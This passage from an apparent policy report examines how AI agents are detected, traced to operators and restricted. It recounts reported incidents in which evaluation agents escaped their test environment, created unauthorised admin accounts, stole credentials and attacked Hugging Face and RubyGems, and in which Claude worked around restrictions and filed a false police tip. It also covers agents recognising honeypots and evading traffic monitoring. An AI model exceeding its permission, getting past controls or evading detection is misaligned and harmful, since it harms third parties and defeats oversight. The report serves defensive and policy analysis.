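Once a website suspects that a visitor is an agent, it may be able to work out which kind. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines request timing, encryption patterns, details of web requests and behaviour on the page. One of its tests uses a button that appears only when the pointer passes over it. Some agents find the button by moving the mouse, while others read it from the page's code. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) uses only the order and timing of an agent's actions to identify the language model behind it. It assumes that the website already knows the visitor is automated, and notes that the order and timing reflect the harness as well as the model.

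*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that attack computer systems. It uses honeypots, decoy systems built to attract attackers, that make each visitor do something revealing to get what it wants. For example, a decoy service might require a written explanation of a change before handing over fake passwords. Models differ in their wording and the details they include, so the text is a clue to which model wrote it. Other tests reveal the harness, for instance by checking how long it waits for a slow reply.

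The researchers chose the models and harnesses in their experiments, so they could check every answer. Their method picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time, and the right harness out of four 92 percent of the time. When they told six of the models to give a false name, the declared names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them. An attacker could use a model or harness that isn't among those tested.

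Pasquini and colleagues say that they identify the software behind an attack, not its operator. Even a correct identification, such as a particular downloadable model in a popular harness, could fit a huge number of operators. Identifying a closed model is more useful, because the victim can then send the time and text of the attack to the company that runs the model, which has account records. Matching identifications can also suggest that two attacks came from the same source, though two attackers might have picked the same software.

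### How much traffic comes from agents

Cloudflare's figures measure shares of web traffic, but they are easy to misread as a count of agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported in June that "agentic bots" accounted for 57.4 percent of web traffic and people for 42.6 percent. The 57.4 percent appears to include every kind of automated visitor. Cloudflare's *AI Insights* page lists a similar measure, the share of page requests by type of client.

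Much of this automated traffic comes from crawlers, which collect pages in bulk and wouldn't count as agents under most registration rules. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, up from 22 percent in spring 2025.

Companies that count agents separately find far fewer of them. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a HUMAN Security report on more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025. Traffic from agents and agent-controlled browsers grew enormously that year but remained a tiny percentage of the total. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, reported that agent traffic fell in nearly every industry after the shopping week in late November 2025, while overall AI bot traffic rose.

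Nobody knows the true number of agents. Each company counts only the agents that its own systems recognise, so it may well count an agent working in its user's browser as a person. The figures also don't show how many agents have a responsible operator on record, so they can't provide the share of unregistered agents required for the earlier base-rate calculation.

Cloudflare now offers websites separate controls for the most popular personal agents, which browse or fetch information at a person's request. A shop could use these controls to admit one company's shopping agent and block another's. But the controls work only on agents that Cloudflare recognises, and they sort agents by product, so a fraudster and the furniture maker would get the same treatment if they used the same product.

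### Counting agents among attackers

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so any visitor is suspicious. This avoids most of the false positives an online shop would get, but the operator still has to tell agents from the many simple bots that attack machines across the internet.

Palisade's honeypot imitates a remote-login server and displays text containing planted instructions. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the think tank IAPS, write that by early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and 14 potential agents, about one per 1.5 million attempts. Three of the 14 were "confirmed", meaning they followed a planted instruction and replied at machine speed. No one had an independent way to check what they were or how many agents the honeypot missed.

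It probably missed some agents, because it would not confirm one that resists planted instructions, and a skilled attacker might not bother with such a low-value target. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots 97 percent of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19 percent of the time without that description.

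Most attackers may never see the planted text. *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026) describes 11 honeypots of the same general type that recorded 177,622 successful logins over 15 days. In 99.23 percent of those logins, the attacker never opened an interactive session, where a user types commands and reads the replies. Text shown on the screen could have had an effect only in the remaining 1,400 or so.

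The Palisade count therefore supports only the conclusion that fully autonomous attackers were rare among visitors to one kind of decoy up to early 2026. The count also predates the July attack on Hugging Face.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys around resources that an agent without an operator would need to keep running, such as chips, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency. The decoys could give early warning of an escaped agent. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to tell such an agent from one that a person still controls, so a decoy would detect an agent without showing whether it had an operator.

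### Twelve traces an investigator could look for

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) considers what independent investigators could learn, mostly from public information, about AI systems operating outside human control. These include agents that escape and acquire their own resources, and agents inside an institution that gradually exceed their role. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 anonymous experts in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (drawing conclusions from public sources). They identified 12 traces such systems might leave, and rated how feasible each is to observe and how much it would help detection.

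| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough, or methods far more advanced, than the goal requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies appearing on other machines | Low, or high with regulatory access | High |
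| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code collections, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Information about the security of vendors and their suppliers | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up infrastructure, such as preferred domain names | Medium | Medium |
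| Odd decisions, such as carrying out a whole attack without outside help | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace or over hours that no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

None of the 12 shows whether an agent is registered. Leaked keys or purchasing records might lead to an operator, but most of the others would show only that something unusual was happening.

The first trace has the most data behind it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents of AI systems scheming or doing something similar. The transcripts came from users' own dealings with AI systems, so the method is less useful to a varnish supplier dealing with a stranger's agent.

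The experts had little confidence in timing as a way to identify agents, because an agent could keep human working hours. They preferred to look at what an agent produces. One said that a human attacker does the minimum needed, while an autonomous agent might disguise an entire program when changing a few lines would do. The browser studies show that mouse movements and typing distinguish current agents from people. But a software engineer who thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences may be right about agents that developers build to imitate people.

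Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory and say they had not validated them against real-world incidents because none had been confirmed. The ratings are therefore informed opinions, and the behaviour ratings are based on interviews with only three people. One of them said that security teams don't usually record whether an attacker used AI, so there is little data to test the ratings against.

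### Traffic to inference providers

What an outsider can see depends on how somebody hosts the agent. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements:

- A company runs an agent in its own cloud account. Outsiders see almost nothing unless the company leaks data or leaves a control panel exposed.
- A software vendor builds an agent into a product for many clients. The vendor can compare activity across all of them, but outsiders can only assess the vendor's security and any list of components it publishes.
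- The agent's loop and tools run on a machine that the operator controls, and the model runs at an inference provider. Each step sends a request to the provider over the internet.
- The operator runs everything locally, using a model with downloadable weights. Outsiders see close to nothing.

The third arrangement is the basis for the paper's boldest claim, that traffic to inference providers is the most reliable structural signal available. One of the experts, a cybersecurity director, says a leading model needs at least eight to 16 GPUs, and some designs need 72 or more. Few companies offer such models, so an agent that depends on one has to keep contacting a small set of known addresses, even if it imitates a person on every website it visits.

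Although the requests are encrypted, an observer on the right network can see the agent's computer repeatedly look up the provider's address and connect to it. The paper quotes the cybersecurity director calling this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

The word "reliable" should be read with some care here, and the paper rates the feasibility of this trace as only medium. The traffic shows that a machine uses a model, but not whether it runs an agent or whether that agent is registered. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is a poor signal and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. The traffic could help to show whose agent it is, but only if the inference provider cooperates, since it knows which account made the requests.

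Whether an observer can use this signal also depends on their position in the network. The varnish supplier sees the agent's order but not its traffic to the model, which travels between two other companies' machines. The cloud company that hosts the loop can see that traffic, as can an internet provider or an employer's network team. An independent investigator with only public information generally can't. The signal is therefore mostly useful to the companies that carry the traffic, although the paper presents it as an outside signal. A cloud company already has it in its own network records.

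The signal disappears if the model runs on the same machine as the loop, or on chips the operator rents. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but several of their experts weren't very worried about it because they thought models on consumer hardware reasoned poorly. One said models running on machines costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push more users towards the big providers.

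That reassurance is already becoming less convincing, because downloadable models are not far behind the leading closed ones. An operator can also rent GPUs instead of relying on a cheap computer or an inference provider. On the earlier estimate, eight rented GPUs could serve hundreds of agents, none of which would contact an inference provider.

People with the most to hide have a particular reason to run agents on downloaded models and rented chips. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 collections of downloadable models that people had modified to remove safety training, with 43.1 million downloads in total. The modified models complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 percent for the originals. If somebody ran one of these models as an agent on rented chips, outsiders would see only what the agent did on their own systems.

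## Tracing an unidentified agent to its operator: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the intruder and recognised it as an AI agent, but the two companies took another week to work out whose it was. Both have published detailed accounts, so the incident is the best real-world test so far of detecting an unidentified agent and tracing it to its operator.

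### From the first action to the public statement

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and a later Hugging Face timeline whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents in a security evaluation. They let the evaluation continue. |
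| July 5 | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server. OpenAI takes the server offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its security evaluations. |
| July 9, 02:28 | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovers. |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production machine first gives the agents internal data. |
| July 13, 14:14 | The agents take the last recovered action as Hugging Face contains the intrusion. |
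| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing the operator or the model. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data. |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert about agents on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. |
| July 20 | The two companies link their investigations. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly states that its models were responsible. |

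Hugging Face presumably noticed the intruder some time before it ended the intrusion, so the last recovered action gives an upper limit on the time it took to detect it:

From the first recovered action: July 9, 02:28 to July 13, 14:14 ≈ 108 hours

From entry into production: July 11, 04:38 to July 13, 14:14 ≈ 58 hours.

The shorter figure is fairer to Hugging Face, because the agents had not reached its production systems before Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

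Attribution took much longer:

From the first recovered action to the link: July 9 to July 20 = 11 days

From containment to the link: July 13 to July 20 = 7 days.

The public learned the operator's name a day after that.

OpenAI's alert on July 19 came more than ten days after the first recovered action, and it concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found the connection to the attack less than 36 hours after they began investigating. They had also handled the alerts of June 27 and July 5, and had no trouble identifying whose agents were involved either time.

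### How Hugging Face knew that it was an agent

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through a combination of signals from a system that uses a language model to sort through its security records. Its analysts then ran their own AI agents over the log of the attacker's actions and eventually recovered about 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days.

The attacker's behavior is better evidence of an AI agent than that number, since a simple script can send thousands of requests a minute. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the attacker kept replacing failed approaches with new ones. An ordinary script would not have improvised like this, and a human team could hardly have kept up that pace day and night. Hugging Face also thought the attacker's software looked like a harness built for security research, and saw the work moving across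 many short-lived sandboxes.

Hugging Face was right that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it could not identify the model. In its July 16 disclosure, it suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a downloadable model that had none. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and OpenAI was running both with reduced safeguards to test what they could do. Hugging Face had apparently not considered that a developer might be testing its own models.

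It also couldn't tell how many agents there were, because counting them required access to OpenAI's internal records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, compared with the 700 or so that took part in the attack.

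### What identified OpenAI

Stolen credentials linked Hugging Face's intruder to OpenAI's agents. The agents had stored files in somebody else's account at a hosting service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. It then reported two more matches from its own investigation: the same Organization 1 account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

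Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, concludes from a conference talk by OpenAI that the company discovered its own responsibility through this exchange. The two companies compared their findings and saw that some matched, without having to identify the model from its writing style or the harness from its timing.

They could perhaps have done so earlier. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only to ask about its own data, and neither company realised that the operator was talking to the victim. OpenAI's report doesn't state when Hugging Face found the server name or whether the name obviously pointed to OpenAI. If it did, Hugging Face might have been able to identify the operator without help.

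### What OpenAI, Modal and Hugging Face could each see

OpenAI was the agents' developer, operator and inference provider. Its computing power ran the models, and it had their written reasoning and tool requests, but it did not examine enough of this material in time. OpenAI now monitors models' reasoning automatically, and it says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but it is the company's own judgement, made after it knew the outcome.

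A customer of the sandbox host Modal ran a security-testing application that was open to the internet without a login. From July 9 the agents ran commands in that customer's sandbox and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or the isolation between customers. Its records would presumably have shown a legitimate customer's sandbox making more outside connections than usual. Because the models were running at OpenAI and only their commands reached Modal, a search for agents among Modal's customers might have found nothing.

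Hugging Face could see the activity on its own machines, but some of it appeared under the names of real users whose credentials had leaked and who had nothing to do with the attack. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* points out that the target of an attack has only its own records, which are much less complete than the operator's. Hugging Face partly made up for this by retrieving some of the agents' logs from the sandbox at Modal while it was stopping the intrusion. Those logs, from a machine that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI, were the best evidence and the basis for Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions.

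OpenAI's review later found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. In two of these, they had only read data, which an owner would have had little chance of noticing. The operator was probably the only party that could connect all four accounts to one attack.

### The activity in May

The recovered actions start on July 9, but agents from OpenAI had been active on Hugging Face two months earlier. In September 2026, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters that he had found activity dating from May 13. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports him as saying that the agents took over two users' accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought the agents were testing the network for ways in, but found no evidence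 that the agents had succeeded.

OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its August report describes an agent that used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token that day to look for a missing file. But researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go further than that. Two outside experts agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

If the count starts on May 13, the link on July 20 took 68 days instead of 11. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this behaviour at the time. That is plausible but not certain, because OpenAI went ahead with its evaluations despite other warnings on June 27 and July 5, much closer to the attack.

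Another case from May took even longer to trace. From May 11, agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, which suspended new sign-ups for several days. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents four months later. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author, but this is weak evidence because anyone could have added it. The packages also fetched web pages using the same methods as agents on a German wiki that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this similarity the most convincing evidence.

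After the researchers published, OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems activity and described the agents' tasks as benign. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees had not realised its agents were responsible until the Nightingale Collective found the evidence. If so, OpenAI failed for four months to recognise its own agents, although it had far better access to their records than anyone else.

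### Analysis: would the proposed rule have shortened either delay?

Neither company has tested a registration rule against the incident. The answers here are inferences from the published timelines.

A KYC check would not have helped detect the agents, since OpenAI would have passed it. At Modal, the check would have identified the customer whose sandbox the agents were misusing, and at Hugging Face, the people whose credentials had leaked. Even accurate information could have led investigators to these victims instead of the operator.

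Identity checks might have helped Hugging Face's analysts a little. They first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own hardware. A provider that had verified Hugging Face's security team in advance could have let it use the commercial models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme of this kind afterwards. Earlier access would probably have saved little time, since the analysis on GLM-5.2 took only hours.

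Registering the agents would have made little difference either. Agents using other people's credentials had no reason to show a registry number, so Hugging Face would have had none to look up. It is also unclear who would have enforced registration, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own infrastructure and would have been checking itself.

The registry's list of emergency contacts might have been more useful than its list of agents. On July 13 Hugging Face could have sent its evidence to every large operator and asked each to search its records. If OpenAI had recognised the server name or the Organization 1 account that day, attribution would have come seven days sooner. If the two companies had compared evidence properly on July 17, when they were already in contact, it would have come three days sooner. Both figures are upper limits, because Hugging Face may not have found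 those clues by then and OpenAI might have searched badly. Security teams could keep such a contact list without registering any agents.

Signed requests would not have identified the agents' operator in July. The agents avoided the internet route that OpenAI had approved, so signing software on that route would not have signed their requests. Hugging Face could not have blocked every unsigned request without shutting out most of its users. Even if Modal had given its customer's sandbox a certificate, the certificate would have identified the customer rather than OpenAI.

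Signatures might have worked better in May. According to OpenAI's report, the agent looking for the missing file on May 13 had permission to use the internet through a gateway that OpenAI controlled. If the gateway had signed each request, Hugging Face could have seen immediately that the requests came from OpenAI. It might not have found this suspicious, because a customer can legitimately give an OpenAI agent access to their Hugging Face account. To rule that out, the signature would have needed to show that the agent belonged to OpenAI's internal research. Even without that detail, attribution would have taken minutes once anybody became suspicious.

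OpenAI could also have compared its running agents with a registry, as the Five Eyes guidance recommends. That comparison would probably have found nothing wrong, since the agents belonged to evaluations and training runs that OpenAI had started. However, the agents created two unauthorised administrator accounts on June 26, and responders found evidence of such an account on July 5. A daily check against a list of approved accounts might have exposed them by June 27, 12 days before the first recovered action.

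Earlier detection would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI learned of the server takeover before July 9 but resumed its evaluations after fixing the weaknesses it had found. Its report says that leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages to each other were. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That instruction would probably have mattered more in this incident than any registry entry.

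The main difficulty is that registration records who is responsible for an agent, whereas these agents went wrong by exceeding their permission. OpenAI could have been a registered operator with an accurate entry for every agent, including a statement that the agent had no permission to use the internet, and the registry still could not have stopped the agents from acting outside their authorisation. At most, Hugging Face could have used the registry to find out whom to call, provided that it had some way of connecting the intruder to an entry.

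Identifying OpenAI as the operator left open what should happen to the company. In August, Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. One of the bills in Congress would extend that law to agents' operators.

### Anthropic's false police tip

Anthropic found similar problems when it reviewed its own models' behaviour. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

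In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay was several times longer than the 11 days in the Hugging Face case, although the action was far simpler. One likely reason is that the false tip damaged nothing, so the police treated it as spam and had no particular reason to ask where it came from. Hugging Face had to investigate a damaged system and replace credentials. The operator may be the only party likely to notice harms as small as a false tip.

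Signed requests look more promising here than in the July attack. If Claude used an internet connection that Anthropic had approved, Anthropic could have signed the submission, and a police website that checked signatures could have rejected it or contacted Anthropic the same day. The police would have had to adopt the protocol first. A tip line has good reason to accept anonymous messages, but it could still have asked for proof of identity from any visitor that declared itself an agent.

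A KYC check or a registry entry without a signature would have added little, for the same reason as at Hugging Face. Anthropic was easy to identify as a company, but the police had nothing connecting the tip to it.

### Why these cases are easier than most

OpenAI and Anthropic are large companies with known addresses, security staff and extensive logs. Both eventually told the people affected, at least in the cases they had recognised. None of this would be true of a fraudster who rented chips under a stolen name and deleted the logs every night.

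The link on July 20 depended on the operator's cooperation, since OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. A criminal operator would not have done so, and Hugging Face would have had only the sandbox at Modal, the storage account and a server name to go on. To learn more, it would have needed information from the companies behind them or through a court. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16, but there is no way to know how long an investigation would have taken without OpenAI's help, or whether it would have succeeded.

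The known cases are also a biased sample. They include only incidents that somebody noticed, and only those that were successfully traced have an attribution time. An average of those times would therefore make tracing look faster than it is.

Researchers have already found traces that they can't attribute. In late August, researchers searching for unauthorised agents found more than 15,000 edits on the German wiki, according to Reuters. A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers then began looking for similar sites. By September 10 they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read the messages, but they had not been able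 to connect the agents on most of the newly found sites to any company.

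## Acting against an unregistered agent, and what enforcement costs

A compute provider can act against an agent before anyone traces its operator, because the agent needs the provider's machines to keep running. Providers can already close an account, cut a server off from the network or reduce the hardware a customer may use, and their contracts usually allow this when a customer breaks the terms of service. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because a provider that rents out hardware usually doesn't know which model is running.

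No law or standard appears to specify how a provider should respond to an unregistered agent. A registration rule would need to specify this, because many flags will be wrong and an outage can do far more harm than a missing registry entry.

### From a notice to a shared block

The table shows one workable order of responses, from mildest to most severe. No provider has tested it as a whole.

| Response | Who could impose it | Enough evidence | Remedy for a wrongly flagged customer | Danger for a hospital or bank |
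|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Provider | One automated flag | Reply with a registry number or an explanation | Nobody reads the message |
| Deadline to register | Provider, if the law or its terms require registration | A flag and no convincing reply | Ask an employee to review the case, which stops the clock | The deadline passes while the right person is away |
| Limits on speed, network access or tools | Provider | Two independent signs, or a complaint with records | Review within hours | Payments time out, or test results arrive late |
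| Suspension | Provider, or a court or authority with the legal power | Signs of harm, or a missed deadline that an employee has checked | Review by someone new, then by an outside body | An essential service stops |
| Preserving evidence | Provider, at its own decision or a government's request | The same as for suspension | Deletion of the copy | The copy contains patient or account records |
| Report to authorities | Provider | Signs of a crime | A correction sent to the same authority | Confidential records reach investigators |
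| Block shared among providers | A group of providers under agreed rules | Proof of deliberate evasion or serious harm, confirmed by an outsider | One appeal that binds every member | The backup provider refuses service too |

How much evidence a provider needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a flagged workload really is a harmful agent, B the harm that stopping it would prevent, and C the harm of stopping a legitimate workload. Stopping the workload does more good than harm on average when

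p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose stopping a harmful agent prevents $20,000 of damage. If a wrongful suspension would cost a small firm $5,000, the provider should be more than 20 percent sure the agent is harmful before suspending it. The threshold rises to 98 percent if the customer is a hospital that would lose $1 million. A notice does so little harm to an innocent customer that a much lower probability would justify sending one.

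For an unregistered agent that only orders varnish, B is close to zero, so a deadline to register makes more sense than immediate suspension. If the operator missed it, the provider would suspend the agent only because operators would otherwise learn to ignore deadlines.

Limiting what an agent can do gives the provider time to investigate. A cloud company can stop a server from contacting new outside machines but leave its connection to the customer's database open. An inference provider can keep answering a customer's messages but refuse tool requests, so the agent can only chat until its operator registers it.

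AI companies already use partial restrictions against hacking. Rašić (2026), in *Personal digital sovereignty*, reports that since June Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has switched from the Fable 5 model to the older Opus 4.8 whenever a classifier flags a message as related to cybersecurity. This happened to a developer who was fixing a bug in their own password manager. The programmer Armin Ronacher got a complete refusal when he asked an agent to download and compile PHP, a common programming language. A few complaints can't show how often the filters are wrong, but losing access to the newest model is clearly a smaller penalty than losing an account.

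A limit can still be serious for some customers. A bank might use an agent to check each card payment for fraud in a second or less. If the provider halves the agent's speed, payments will fail or go through unchecked, and the bank's backup system may not start because the agent is still running. A hospital might use an agent to forward urgent laboratory results. If someone replaces the agent's key and forgets to update the registry, the agent will look unregistered, and suspending the whole account could also stop the patient records system.

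Providers can reduce this danger by suspending individual workloads instead of whole accounts. They could also let hospitals, banks and similar customers identify themselves in advance, and require staff to reach a named contact at the customer by phone before limiting anything. They would need an exception for agents that are attacking other systems, though they could begin by blocking only an agent's connections to its victims. Dishonest customers would claim to be essential, so providers should verify the claim when customers sign up.

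Appeals have to be quick, because a small firm could lose a week's orders while it waits. The customer needs to know which server the provider flagged, why, and what evidence would clear it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms. But it requires only online platforms to have an internal complaints system, and many cloud services are not platforms. A registration rule could extend that duty to them and end a restriction if the provider misses its review deadline, unless the agent is still doing harm.

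Preserving evidence ranks as severe because it is intrusive, but the provider has to do it before switching anything off. Shutting down a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the agent's instructions and keys. In the United States, the government can require a provider to preserve a customer's existing records for 90 days while it seeks a court order, and it can extend that period. A copy of a hospital's server would contain patients' records, so the provider should encrypt it and release it only under such an order.

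Providers may not know where to report an agent. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House that recommends internal controls. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. Police and cybersecurity agencies can take reports of crimes, but an unregistered agent may not have committed one. Secret reporting can also prevent appeals. American banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions without telling the customer, so the customer can't correct a mistaken report.

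The shared block is the most severe response because it can shut an operator out of most of the market. Without it, a suspended operator can move to another provider the same day, but sharing the block also extends one provider's mistake to all the others. Mastercard runs a comparable list of merchants whose card-payment accounts were closed for reasons such as fraud. An entry normally lasts five years, and a merchant who disputes it generally has to persuade the company that made it. Entries on a list of agent operators should expire sooner, and appeals should not depend on the provider that made the entry.

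Governments can act more bluntly. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer to comply with a US national-security order, according to Blockchain Commons, which promotes computing outside central control. The models were only days old, so the disruption was minor. The same order against an established model would stop the furniture maker's agent as well as the one that caused the trouble. A registry could reduce the need for such broad measures by helping authorities find the particular accounts they want to stop.

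### Enforcement by websites, banks and payment firms

Websites, banks and payment firms can refuse agents without credentials, whatever the compute provider does. Whether they do depends on how much they would lose by dealing with a bad agent.

Suppose the varnish supplier makes $40 on an honest order and loses $160 of stock on a fraudulent one. Orders from agents without credentials stay profitable until one in five is fraudulent, so the supplier has little reason to turn them away. If the law also made the supplier pay an average of $1,000 for harm that each fraudulent agent caused elsewhere, the break-even point would fall to one in 30.

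Arbel and colleagues suggest this kind of joint liability. They would also shut unregistered agents out of the legitimate financial system and punish anyone who presents false credentials. Their lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, and activities such as driving, where an agent can injure strangers. This version looks better for small shops, because under full joint liability a cautious supplier might refuse every agent, including the furniture maker's.

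Some merchants already block agents. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* predicts that they will keep doing so until a common identity standard exists. The firm invests in blockchain companies, which hope to supply that standard, so the prediction also serves its financial interest. Blocking agents can inconvenience people too, since websites may ask visitors to prove they are human.

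Banks have a stronger incentive than shops to check their customers because regulators can fine them if they don't. Banks can also freeze money, which a compute provider cannot. Hadfield and colleagues suggest compliance checks before an agent may make payments, limits on the kinds of transaction it may carry out, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. A mistaken freeze could leave the furniture maker unable to pay its suppliers, so the bank would need an appeal process as fast as the compute provider's.

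Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They consider know-your-customer (KYC) checks too burdensome to apply evenly across the whole economy. As a first step, AI companies could train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has authorised it. This would restrain agents that run on those companies' models, but someone with a downloadable model could train it to stop refusing.

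Hidden cryptocurrency is worth little to an agent until it can buy compute, hardware or energy. Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen observe in their August 2026 essay, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, that people sell these things for ordinary money through channels the law can reach. Compute providers are therefore a useful place to check payments as well as identities, although the check fails at any marketplace that accepts cryptocurrency without vetting buyers.

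### Where refused operators could go

If one provider refuses an operator, the operator might turn to a foreign provider, a peer-to-peer market or its own hardware. It is hard to know how much capable compute exists outside the large clouds, because companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own.

Figures for data centres of all kinds show roughly where computing capacity is located. In Biometric Update's *Self brings identity verification to universal basic compute initiative*, Rene Reinsberg, the chief executive of the identity company Self, says high-income countries have 77 percent of the world's capacity and low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent. Middle-income countries, which in 2025 still included China, would then have almost 23 percent. If every high-income country adopted a rule, it would cover most of the world's capacity. But on the earlier estimate, 700 agents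 need only about 24 chips, so a tiny fraction of the remaining capacity could run a large number of agents.

The hardware an open-weight model needs depends mainly on its size, because its weights have to fit in the chips' memory:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 60 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs 15 gigabytes and fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it still needs seven H100s. Actual requirements are somewhat higher because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

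Operators can therefore move to home hardware easily if they can accept a small model, but running a large one there is expensive. The difference matters because models under 30 billion parameters struggled to finish the sequence in Anthropic's self-replication tests, though it will matter less as small models improve.

Peer-to-peer compute markets fall between renting from a cloud provider and owning the hardware, and those that no company runs are hard for anyone to shut down. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) calls this resistance to shutdown "infrastructural hardness" and argues that an agent's degree of independence varies with it. By that measure, an agent on an ordinary cloud server has very little independence, even if it pays its own bills.

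An international agreement could narrow the gaps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes one for large training runs. It would combine measures to prevent violations, such as KYC and chip licences, with fines and the seizure of illicit chips after violations occur. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing a training cluster with tens of thousands of chips, but they are less likely to notice a few dozen chips running agents in an ordinary office.

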